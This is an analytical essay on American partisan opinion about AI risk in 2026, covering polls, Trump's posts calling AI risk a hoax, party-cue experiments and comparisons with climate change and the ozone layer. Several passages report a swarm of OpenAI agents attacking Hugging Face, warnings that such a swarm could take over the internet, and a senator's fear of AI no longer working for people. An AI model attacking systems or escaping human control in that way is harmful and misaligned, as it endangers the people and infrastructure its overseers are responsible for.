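The widest partisan gap on AI came from a question that named two politicians. In early 2026 Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have, a gap of 65 points. According to Annenberg's announcement, this was the smallest gap of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on the economy, immigration and inflation. But the same people were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little, and 7 points apart on whether AI would harm the country. When a question names party leaders, many people probably answer based on their view of the leaders.

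Pollsters also have to decide how to count independents who lean towards a party. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 28% of adults called themselves Republicans and another 18% leaned Republican, while 27% called themselves Democrats and 22% leaned Democratic. Pew counts leaners with the party they lean to, so they make up about two-fifths of its Republicans and almost half of its Democrats. A pollster that counted them as independents might well find wider gaps between the parties, because committed party members tend to hold their party's positions more consistently.

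Annenberg, too, counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. Ipsos seems to have done the same, since it classified only 477 of its 4,415 respondents as independents. The remaining independents are a small group that is easy to mismeasure. Annenberg published two figures for the share of independents who said in early 2026 that the government had done too little, 72% in its announcement and 61% in its full results. The full results also count people who named no party as independents, which may explain the difference. The figures for Democrats and Republicans are the same in both.

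Pew sorts people by their current party, so its group of Republicans changed between 2023 and 2025 as people joined and left the party. Switching alone is unlikely to explain the fall in Republican concern from 59% to 50%, so some Republicans almost certainly changed their minds. For switching to explain the whole fall, 18 people for every 100 Republicans in 2023 would have had to join the party unconcerned or leave it concerned, with nobody moving the other way.

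Grouping people by how they voted avoids some of this movement but leaves out everyone who did not vote. The term "Trump voters" also covers different people in different polls. In the Reuters poll it means those who chose him in 2020, while in the data centre poll of July 2026 it means those who chose him in 2024.

Annenberg's surveys are better for detecting changes of mind, because 1,241 people took part in both and Annenberg had recorded their party beforehand. Among these people, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points, almost exactly as much as in the full samples. Most of the Republicans who turned against data centres were therefore already Republicans before they did so.

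The repeated interviews also give an idea of how firm people's views are. Their early 2026 answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 with their answers a few months later, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The totals hardly moved over that period, so many individual changes must have cancelled out.

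## What happened after Trump called AI risk a hoax?

On 14 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Trump wrote in posts on Truth Social that fear of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. He blamed Democrats for it and compared it to global warming. This signalled a party position far more plainly than anything in his executive orders or in Vance's Paris speech. Pollsters surveyed voters just before the posts and for weeks afterwards, so their results are a rough test of whether Republican voters adopted his view.

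### What set off the posts

Trump was responding to warnings that came mostly from the AI industry. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said the week before Trump's posts that people who build language models privately believe AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade.

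On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his call to slow AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he feared a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman backed him that weekend and wrote that competition did not justify recklessness.

In Ireland on the Sunday, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026). Share prices fell on Monday morning on the news that AI's growth might slow, The Indian Express reports in *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026). Trump had reason to mind the fall. The columnist Anita Chabria, who opposes his position, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* that AI was holding up an otherwise weak economy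 just before an election.

### What Trump claimed

In one post Trump wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into American cities, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He blamed the "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and likened it to their "Global Warming Scam". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China.

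Supporters who already thought the impeachments and the climate warnings were dishonest could take these comparisons as a reason to dismiss a warning about AI without reading it, which is the habit Kahan described. But Democrats were an odd target that week, because the best-known warnings came from the heads of AI companies, including Musk, who was spending heavily on Republican candidates.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", implying that their request was suspicious. Sacks and Andreessen make a coherent version of this argument, that large companies want rules because the rules hurt smaller rivals more. But if the rules would bankrupt the large companies too, as Trump wrote, the companies would not have that motive, and their executives are more likely to be sincerely afraid.

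In the same series of posts, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Calling AI risk a hoax implies that AI is not dangerous, but these remarks imply that it is dangerous and that Trump has it under control. A loyal Republican could accept the second message and still tell a pollster that AI is a threat.

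*Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump repeated the claim on 19 September, this time writing that the hoax had begun with attacks on data centres.

### Who followed him

Vance called the AI executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything". Sacks repeated the hoax claim at a Politico event and described an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public. The day before Trump's posts, Sacks had been more careful, telling the leading companies to slow down on their own if their models frightened them.

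Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended Trump by narrowing the claim, telling reporters that the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. Hardly any prominent AI critics had predicted that with certainty. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who had estimated a roughly 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Someone can agree with Johnson that humanity will probably survive and still find a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

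More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who had stayed close to Trump on most issues, also said he did not see the concerns as a hoax. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk" that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people, the kind of loss of control Trump had mocked. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier."

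Kevin Cramer, a senator from North Dakota, called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgment about voters rather than AI. Some of these Republicans may have based their positions on the evidence about AI, and others on polls.

A dozen or so lawmakers are also a small part of a congressional party with well over 200 members. Other Republicans in Congress deeply distrusted the largest AI companies and dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Their distrust gave them a reason to believe that AI is safe. Bannon also distrusted the companies, but he saw that as a reason to fear AI. He told a conference that week not to trust anything AI's "oligarchs" said, rejected the charge that people who want to slow down are helping China, and asked for time "to make the right decision".

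Ted Cruz declined to call the danger a hoax, but he did not offer AI companies help in reducing it. At a Senate hearing he told them, "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't," while opposing the antitrust exemption they wanted so that they could slow down together.

Democrats signaled the opposite to their voters. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona said that if a strong and smart president was AI's only guardrail, "we're doomed".

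### Why the posts are only a rough experiment

Trump's posts look like a natural experiment, an event that exposes people to something new without a researcher arranging it. They appeared on known dates and took a clear position. If Republican voters adopted his view, their worry about AI should have fallen after 14 September, most of all among those who follow politics closely.

A proper experiment would also need a comparable group of Republicans who never heard about the posts. No such group exists, because newspapers and television carried the story everywhere. Republicans also kept hearing other news about AI, and they heard from Kennedy and Bannon as well as Trump.

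The posts could have changed Democrats' views too. Democrats who distrust Trump may become more worried about AI because he says it is safe. The party gap would then widen even if Republicans' views stayed the same, and detecting this would require polling both parties.

Trump's message also changed. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord with six companies, including some whose leaders he had just mocked. People polled in October had heard him call the danger a hoax and then seen him ask the industry to guard against it.

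### The week of the posts

The New York Times and Siena College polled 1,503 likely voters from 8 to 13 September, finishing the day before Trump posted. According to Stan, 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 47% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. Trump's posts cannot have caused that 28-point gap. The opposition of nearly half of Republicans also undercuts his description of it as a Democratic invention.

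A small online survey of 1,007 likely voters, on 15 and 16 September, caught the first reaction. *Trump and AI* (2026), the one-page sheet of its results, does not name the pollster, so it deserves less weight than the others. The questions were well timed, though:

| Likely voters, 15–16 September 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of his job | 77% | 4% |
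| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 40% | 4% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 42% | 10% |
| Prioritize safety in AI | 73% | 80% |
| Prioritize innovation in AI | 18% | 10% |
| Think Trump prioritizes innovation | 42% | 63% |
| Think Trump prioritizes safety | 28% | 3% |

Republicans were about half as likely to approve of Trump's AI policy as of his work in general. Most of the difference came from people who were unsure, not from people who disapproved. The unsure may not have known what the policy was.

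At least some Republicans knew they disagreed with him. If 73% put safety first and 42% thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15% must have done both. But it is easy to favour "safety", and the survey didn't ask what people would give up for it. Someone who took it to mean safe chatbots for children would have picked the same answer as someone who took it to mean halting the most powerful models.

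YouGov polled 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most thought America had to develop it faster than China. CBS News concluded that people's views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Their views were more closely related to whether they expected AI to take jobs.

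A few days after the president called the danger a hoax, most Americans still feared AI that acts on its own, and party explained little of the difference between those who were hopeful and those who weren't. This is some evidence against a strong, immediate effect of party cues. It is weaker evidence against a slow effect, since in Lenz's cases people first had to learn where their party stood.

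### A 22-point gap on speed

Among the polls taken soon after the posts, the widest gap between Democrats and Republicans came from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organization. It polled adults from 24 to 28 September, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing "too fast". Among all adults, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

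Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. A party's share in a poll is less certain than the national figure because it rests on fewer interviews, and a gap between two parties is less certain still. Suppose that 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats took part, which would be ordinary for a national poll. The margin of error for the gap, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be:

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 400 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points

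Pollsters weight their samples to resemble the population, which typically makes the margin of error somewhat larger, perhaps 8 points. The true gap would then probably be between 14 and 30 points. Even with only 100 people from each party, the margin would be about 16 points, so there would still be a gap.

Showing that the gap had grown would be much harder, because an earlier poll would have its own margin of error. With two polls of this size, the margin of error for the change would be about 11 points. If AP-NORC had asked the same question in August and found a 14-point gap, the 8-point increase to 22 could still have been due to sampling error.

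Part of the gap probably predated the posts. In January 2026, six in ten registered voters told Fox News that AI use was moving too fast, and Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to think so (Fox News, *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, 2026). The national share in September was only slightly higher. A single poll in late September cannot show how much of the gap Trump created.

Most Republicans and most Democrats also agreed in the same AP-NORC poll that it was important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important. But Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China. A Republican who fears losing control of AI may still think its speed is about right, because they think slowing down would let China take the lead. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico,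 told the Associated Press she worried that AI would make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

Neither party was clearly trusted to handle AI. Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped for it, and roughly three in ten in each party chose neither. This fits Navigator Research's finding from the previous December. Two-thirds of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

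### Extinction and nearer dangers

In October, Ipsos polled Americans for ABC News and The Washington Post about specific harms from AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives these shares, but for hacking and job losses it reports only that majorities in every party saw a high risk.

| See a "high risk" that AI will lead to | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
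|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | – |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | – |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 36% | 66% | 30 points |
| Human extinction | 33% | 24% | 40% | 16 points |

The gap between the parties was almost twice as wide on inequality as on extinction, the risk Trump had singled out. If his posts had created these differences, we would expect the extinction gap to be the widest. Democrats and Republicans have argued about inequality for generations, and many people probably answered that question with opinions they already had about the economy. The extinction gap could similarly come from how much people already trusted companies and the government to prevent a disaster.

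Most Republicans did not accept Trump's broad claim that "all other things bad" about AI were a hoax. Majorities of the party saw a high risk of hacking, job losses and people losing the ability to decide for themselves. Johnson's narrower version was closer to their views. About three-quarters of Republicans did not see a high risk of extinction, and neither did 60% of Democrats.

Still, a month after Trump called AI risk a Democratic hoax, nearly a quarter of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would wipe out humanity. A few may have answered carelessly, as in any poll, but nearly a quarter is a large share for a belief that their party's leaders had ridiculed.

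Earlier surveys showed worry shifting from Republicans to Democrats, and the 16-point gap continues that shift. But ABC's pollsters asked about a "high risk" and the earlier pollsters did not, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

### Comparing before and after

Polls that repeat a question are the best guide to whether opinion changed. In early October, Reuters and Ipsos found that 62% of Americans thought AI could threaten humankind. That was about the same share as fourteen months earlier, in August 2025, even though OpenAI's agents had since attacked Hugging Face, several heads of AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and the president had called the danger a hoax.

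This share is almost twice the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in ABC's poll, although Ipsos ran both polls in the same month. The wording probably explains most of the difference, because someone can think AI could threaten humankind without thinking the risk is high.

The steady Reuters/Ipsos total shows only that concern did not collapse overall after the posts. Concern could still have risen in one party and fallen in the other, as it did in Pew's polls between 2023 and 2025 while the total stayed steady.

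The closest comparisons for the parties themselves come from pairs of similar but not identical questions. Fox News asked registered voters for their general opinion of AI in April (Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*), and in May 2026 it asked whether AI rules should put protecting the public before innovation (Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026)).

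| Subject | Before the posts | After the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Protect the public first: Republicans 77%, Democrats 83% (Fox News, May) | Safety first: Republicans 73%, Democrats 80% (*Trump and AI*, 15–16 September) |
| Republicans' general view of AI | 53% favourable (Fox News, April) | 51% say good for society (ABC News, October) |
| Democrats' general view of AI | 61% unfavourable (Fox News, April) | 63% say bad for society (ABC News, October) |

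Republicans seem to have been no more favorable toward AI in October than in April, and the gap over safety was about as small two days after the posts as it had been in May. Each comparison mixes different pollsters, wordings and groups of people, so a real change of several points could have gone undetected, though a mass conversion of Republicans to AI optimism would have been much harder to miss.

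These comparisons suggest that the posts had little effect on Republicans' general view of AI. The posts could still have had a smaller effect on the specific fear of extinction, but there are no good figures by party from just before and just after them. Trump's posts may also have made Republicans less worried while the summer's break-ins made them more worried, so that the two effects cancelled out.

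### What voters said in November

In CBS News' exit poll for the 3 November elections, most voters said AI did more harm than good, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Exit polls are very large. NBC News planned to survey more than 75,000 voters nationally, by phone, online and at more than 450 polling places in 15 states with close Senate races, according to *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (The Blaze, 2026).

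In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News found that most self-described Republicans also opposed a local data centre, even though most of them voted for Republican candidates.

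NBC, CNN and CBS may report slightly different exit poll figures for what looks like the same question. Networks adjust their exit polls to match the vote count as it comes in, so a figure from election night can change over the following days, as CBS News warned its own would. A difference of a point or two between networks therefore doesn't show that voters changed their minds or that one network made a mistake.

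A much larger disagreement is over how much AI mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said only 1% of voters in his post-election poll named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, compares this with 41 local votes on data centres, of which the side against development won 40.

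Buchanan's 1% and NBC's 56% can both be right, because a voter who has to choose one issue will usually choose the economy, while a voter who rates data centres separately can call them a major factor alongside several others. CNN's exit poll shows how the list of issues offered affects the answers. Voters chose the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care (8%), foreign policy (4%) and crime (3%) as their top concerns. Those six shares add up to 100%, leaving none for AI.

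Figures on data centres show more clearly than those on extinction whether Republicans sided with Trump or with their neighbours. Trump defended data centres for months and called the campaign against them a hoax, yet most Republican voters still did not want one nearby. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 52% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats had opposed one. Republicans do not seem to have moved towards Trump's position between August and November.

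Several Republican politicians changed their positions after voters did. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, though some permits still went through. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a full moratorium and told voters that his was a pause in name only. Zaller's point that politicians choose their positions by guessing what voters will want fits Abbott better than theories in which voters take their positions from politicians.

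### Why people oppose data centres

When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, they mentioned environmental harm most often (28% of respondents), followed by noise and other damage to the quality of life (15%). Ten per cent mentioned the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry, and that group included people who wanted better regulation as well as any who feared a catastrophe. The 76% should therefore not be read as the share of people who think AI might destroy humanity.

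ABC's October poll allows a rougher check. About two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres in the country, while a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Even if everyone who saw a high risk also opposed data centres, about half of the opponents would still be people who did not.

The two opinions are still connected. CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good were against a local data centre, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. Some people may oppose data centres because they fear AI, and others may have come to distrust AI after a company tried to build a data centre near them. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor (*Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, 2026) that many Americans now judge data centres by what it is like to live near one.

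Republican resistance to Trump's posts on data centres is weak evidence that Republicans would resist him equally on loss of control over AI. They can judge a data centre without his help, from things like the noise at night and their electricity bills. Most people have to rely on somebody else's word about loss of control, because nobody can check a forecast of human extinction from everyday experience.

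## Do people take their view of AI risk from their party or from the evidence?

Polls cannot easily show whom people believe about AI, because people hear from party leaders, companies and journalists at the same time. An experiment can separate these influences by giving different messages to randomly chosen groups. Psychologists and political scientists have run many such experiments on party cues, but hardly any of them are about AI.

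### When the party label outweighs the policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave American students a newspaper report about an invented welfare policy. A generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing. A stringent version paid $250 a month for a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and little else. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

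Cohen told half the students that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy. He told the other half the reverse. The students rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they opposed it. Whether the policy was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

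The students did care about the content when they didn't know where the parties stood. Cohen showed this with 54 liberals in a second experiment and 31 conservatives in a third. He gave some of them the policies alone, and others the policies with party labels that went against type:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | No party named | Labels against type |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals on the generous policy | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans support it) |
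| Liberals on the stringent policy | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats support it) |
| Conservatives on the generous policy | 3.00 | 5.00 (Republicans support it) |
| Conservatives on the stringent policy | 4.71 | 3.57 (Democrats support it) |

Carelessness does not explain these reversals. Conservatives who saw the labels said they read the report as closely as conservatives who did not see them, and they remembered about as many details. Liberals who knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as those who knew little. In a fourth experiment, Cohen found that the labels changed what people assumed about the policy's factual qualities and its moral meaning. Something similar could happen with AI. A Republican who hears Trump call AI risk a hoax may stop thinking of hackers when a pollster mentions AI risk and start picturing robots marching into cities.

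Cohen's samples were small and consisted of students with strong political views. The cue also described a nearly unanimous party, whereas Republican lawmakers disagreed publicly about Trump's hoax claim. In the main experiments, the students read politicians' arguments as well as their positions. When Cohen gave 29 liberals only the percentages, Democratic opposition lowered their rating of the generous policy from 5.20 to 4.07, which is close to neutral on the scale.

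Cohen expected party cues to influence people most when the facts are ambiguous and the party's opinion seems relevant. The facts about how likely AI is to escape human control are highly ambiguous. How relevant a party's opinion seems depends on whether people have come to see AI as a political subject.

### Following Trump in both directions

Trump has taken both sides of several political issues, which let the political scientists Barber and Pope (2018) test whether Republicans follow their leader or their principles in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Americans about issues including abortion, guns, climate change and the minimum wage, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, a summary from their university, BYU. One randomly chosen group read liberal statements Trump had actually made, another read conservative ones he had made,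 and a control group read neither. For example, people in the liberal group learned that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour before they gave their own opinion.

Many people moved towards whichever position they had read. Strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to move, even when the position was liberal. Democrats can behave the same way. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* notes that Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama's positions influenced Democrats, though the evidence for Trump's influence was stronger.

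People who knew little moved most in the experiment, where everyone read the party cue. Outside an experiment, well-informed voters usually respond first, because voters who ignore politics often miss the cue. If Trump's posts about AI had the same effect as the cue in the experiment, it might show up first among people who follow the news, then spread to others if he kept repeating the claim.

Trump has also given Republicans two cues on AI, first the hoax posts and then the Accord, so a Republican who only wanted to agree with him could have given a pollster either answer.

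### Does a party cue stop people listening?

A cue can influence people by adding one more opinion from somebody they respect, or by making them ignore whatever the other side says. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging*, describe an experiment designed to distinguish between these effects.

In September 2021, researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Biden, as Halber reports in *Study: Voters are open to messages that go against their party doctrine*. The survey covered 24 issues, including tariffs on Chinese goods and the death penalty. Each participant gave opinions on several of these issues, using a seven-point scale. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that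 he supported waterboarding terrorism suspects and also read that such methods rarely produce reliable intelligence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Trump voters rate waterboarding at 4.0 if they see neither his position nor the opposing message, 4.4 if they see only his position, and 3.7 if they see only the opposing message. Those who see both should rate it at about 4.1 if they weigh the two texts separately, or about 4.4 if loyalty makes them ignore the message.

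The results followed the first pattern. The leaders' positions often had more influence than the messages, but a message worked about as well on people who had just read their leader's contrary position as on people who hadn't. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, checked the analysis in several other ways and got the same result. The finding is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of the statistical method, though a new experiment with new participants would be a harder test.

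The result suggests that a president can't make his voters ignore evidence with a single post. But the participants saw only the leader's position, without the supporting arguments that party-friendly media usually add. Many probably also knew beforehand where Trump and Biden stood on some of the issues. A long campaign to discredit the people who warn about AI could influence voters more than one sentence in a survey.

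Cohen's students ignored the details of a welfare policy, while the participants in the later experiment responded to arguments. One likely reason is that the students had to work out for themselves what the details meant. A study described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Ryan McKay and a colleague found that party cues had less influence on people who received clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder, however, made no measurable difference.

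Research on other risks can help show how political cues might affect views of AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers working with health authorities tested messages about vaccines and masks. Their paper, *Endorsements vs. information*, reports that endorsements from political figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and that Trump's endorsement polarized responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people.

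The other study concerned solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Like advanced AI, it is a new technology that few people can judge from experience. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* found that people trusted a messenger from their own party more than one from the other party, by 1.03 points out of 10 among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats. The messenger's party had a much smaller effect on support for the technology, which rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points when the messenger came from their own party.

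### What researchers have tested on AI

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. Their paper, *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly. The psychology news site PsyPost covered the research in July 2026 in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

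The researchers then statistically sorted people by the pattern of their answers and found four groups. Some expected AI to bring lower prices and better tools for workers. Others expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while the more optimistic preferred retraining and other help with adapting. These views also matched people's existing political preferences.

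The researchers asked about AI's effects on the economy and did not vary what any party leader said, so they did not test whether party cues change people's views. Dolan writes that voters tend to adopt the viewpoint of their chosen leaders, but a single survey cannot show that. The voters may have chosen leaders who already agreed with them, or their values may explain both their choice of leader and their view of AI. The "looming" battle is a forecast. The researchers think politicians could easily exploit the differences they found, which is plausible but has not happened yet.

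A larger study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did include an experiment. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They showed people pairs of proposals for governing AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and was either national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could calculate how much each one affected people's choices.

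Safety had a 12-point advantage over innovation, about four times the advantage that government control had over company control or that international rules had over national ones. People who thought AI was risky preferred safety most strongly. Whether people were on the left or the right made no difference to their preferences and did not help predict whether they thought AI needed regulation at all.

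This is weaker evidence than it first appears that people judge AI by its dangers and not by their politics. Lundgren and Tallberg compared left with right across all seven countries together, and an average that includes China and Brazil could hide a gap between American parties. They also measured how risky people thought AI was without changing it, so a party could have shaped that belief. Finally, no party had endorsed any of the proposals, and Cohen's students also judged policies by their content until they learned which party supported them.

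The research firm Engagious came closest to testing whether evidence or distrust shapes people's views of AI risk. In July and August 2026, it played messages about AI to separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first round's message used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

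In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified by it. The firm says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

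A firm looking for a persuasive case for safety rules ran these small message tests, and it gives no sample size. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole effect. The tests are a reason to run a proper experiment.

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a party cue on people's views of AI risk, and panel surveys have not measured it either. Annenberg interviewed the same people twice in 2026, but finished two months before Trump's posts, so its survey cannot show whether the posts changed anyone's views.

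The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could show Republicans and Democrats Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax, a factual account of the attack on Hugging Face, both texts, or neither, and then ask how likely humans are to lose control of an AI system. If the account worried Republicans only when they had not seen Trump's claim, loyalty would be keeping them from responding to the evidence. If it worried them equally whether or not they had seen the claim, they would be weighing both texts. Researchers could also show some people a warning from a Republican senator to see whether it cancels the effect of Trump's claim. The main difficulty is that many participants would already have heard Trump's view.

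### How climate change divided the parties

Trump compared AI risk to global warming, an issue on which Americans became divided by party over several decades. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In the late 1990s, about half of each party told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

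In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) analyzed Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans kept growing. Education did not close it. Better-educated Democrats worried more about the climate than other Democrats, but among Republicans the link between education and worry was weaker or negative.

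*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes this pattern more generally. When party leaders openly disagree about a scientific subject, their college-educated supporters usually differ more than their less educated supporters do. Educated people are better at recognizing their party's position and finding arguments for it. If AI is becoming a partisan issue as climate change did, the party gap should become widest among educated voters, including many who know a good deal about AI.

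Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied the partisan divide over climate change by looking at which politicians appeared in news coverage of the subject and comparing this with changes in public opinion. They concluded that Republican voters were not only following their own leaders but also, to a large extent, reacting against Democratic politicians, who spoke about climate change often and were easy for Republicans to dislike.

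If that is right, the party gap on AI could grow even if Trump never mentioned AI again. The best-known warnings about AI have come from researchers and company executives, and no Democrat has become as closely linked with them as Al Gore did with climate change. That could change once Democrats run Congress and hold hearings on AI. Democrats who campaign for strict AI rules may help their cause in the short run but make it harder for Republicans to agree later.

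### A danger that did not divide them

Damage to the ozone layer is a useful contrast, because it too was an invisible, worldwide danger that the public could not check. The layer protects people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In the 1970s scientists warned that chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the layer, and in 1985 they reported a hole over Antarctica.

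President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, generally disliked regulation, and some of his officials opposed an international agreement to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Reagan's government nevertheless signed such an agreement, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, and the Senate approved it the next year by 83 votes to 0. The vote is direct evidence only about politicians, but it left voters without opposing party cues to follow.

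| Condition | Climate change | Ozone layer | AI in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Moved further apart over time | Reagan and a unanimous Senate accepted limits | Trump calls the danger a hoax, but other Republicans disagree |
| Cost of acting | Affects most uses of energy | Mostly limited to one group of chemicals, with substitutes on the way | Could slow an industry that investors and the economy depend on |
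| Industry | Many fossil fuel companies resisted limits | DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits | Some leading companies ask for rules, while many investors oppose them |
| Evidence of harm | Built up gradually over decades | Scientists could measure the hole | AI systems have carried out cyberattacks, but extinction is a forecast |

AI risk resembles climate change in having a costly remedy and a hostile president. As with ozone depletion, the industry's leading companies partly accept the danger. AI has also produced dramatic events that people can understand without much science. The biggest advantage in the ozone case was probably that substitutes existed for the harmful chemicals. Nobody had to give up refrigerators, and people more easily believe in a problem when solving it requires little sacrifice. AI has no obvious equivalent, since nobody has found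 a way to make a very powerful system that everyone agrees is safe.

### Did the events of 2026 worry both parties?

Pew and Annenberg have repeated several of their questions, so their surveys can show whether Republicans' and Democrats' answers changed in the same direction after the same events.

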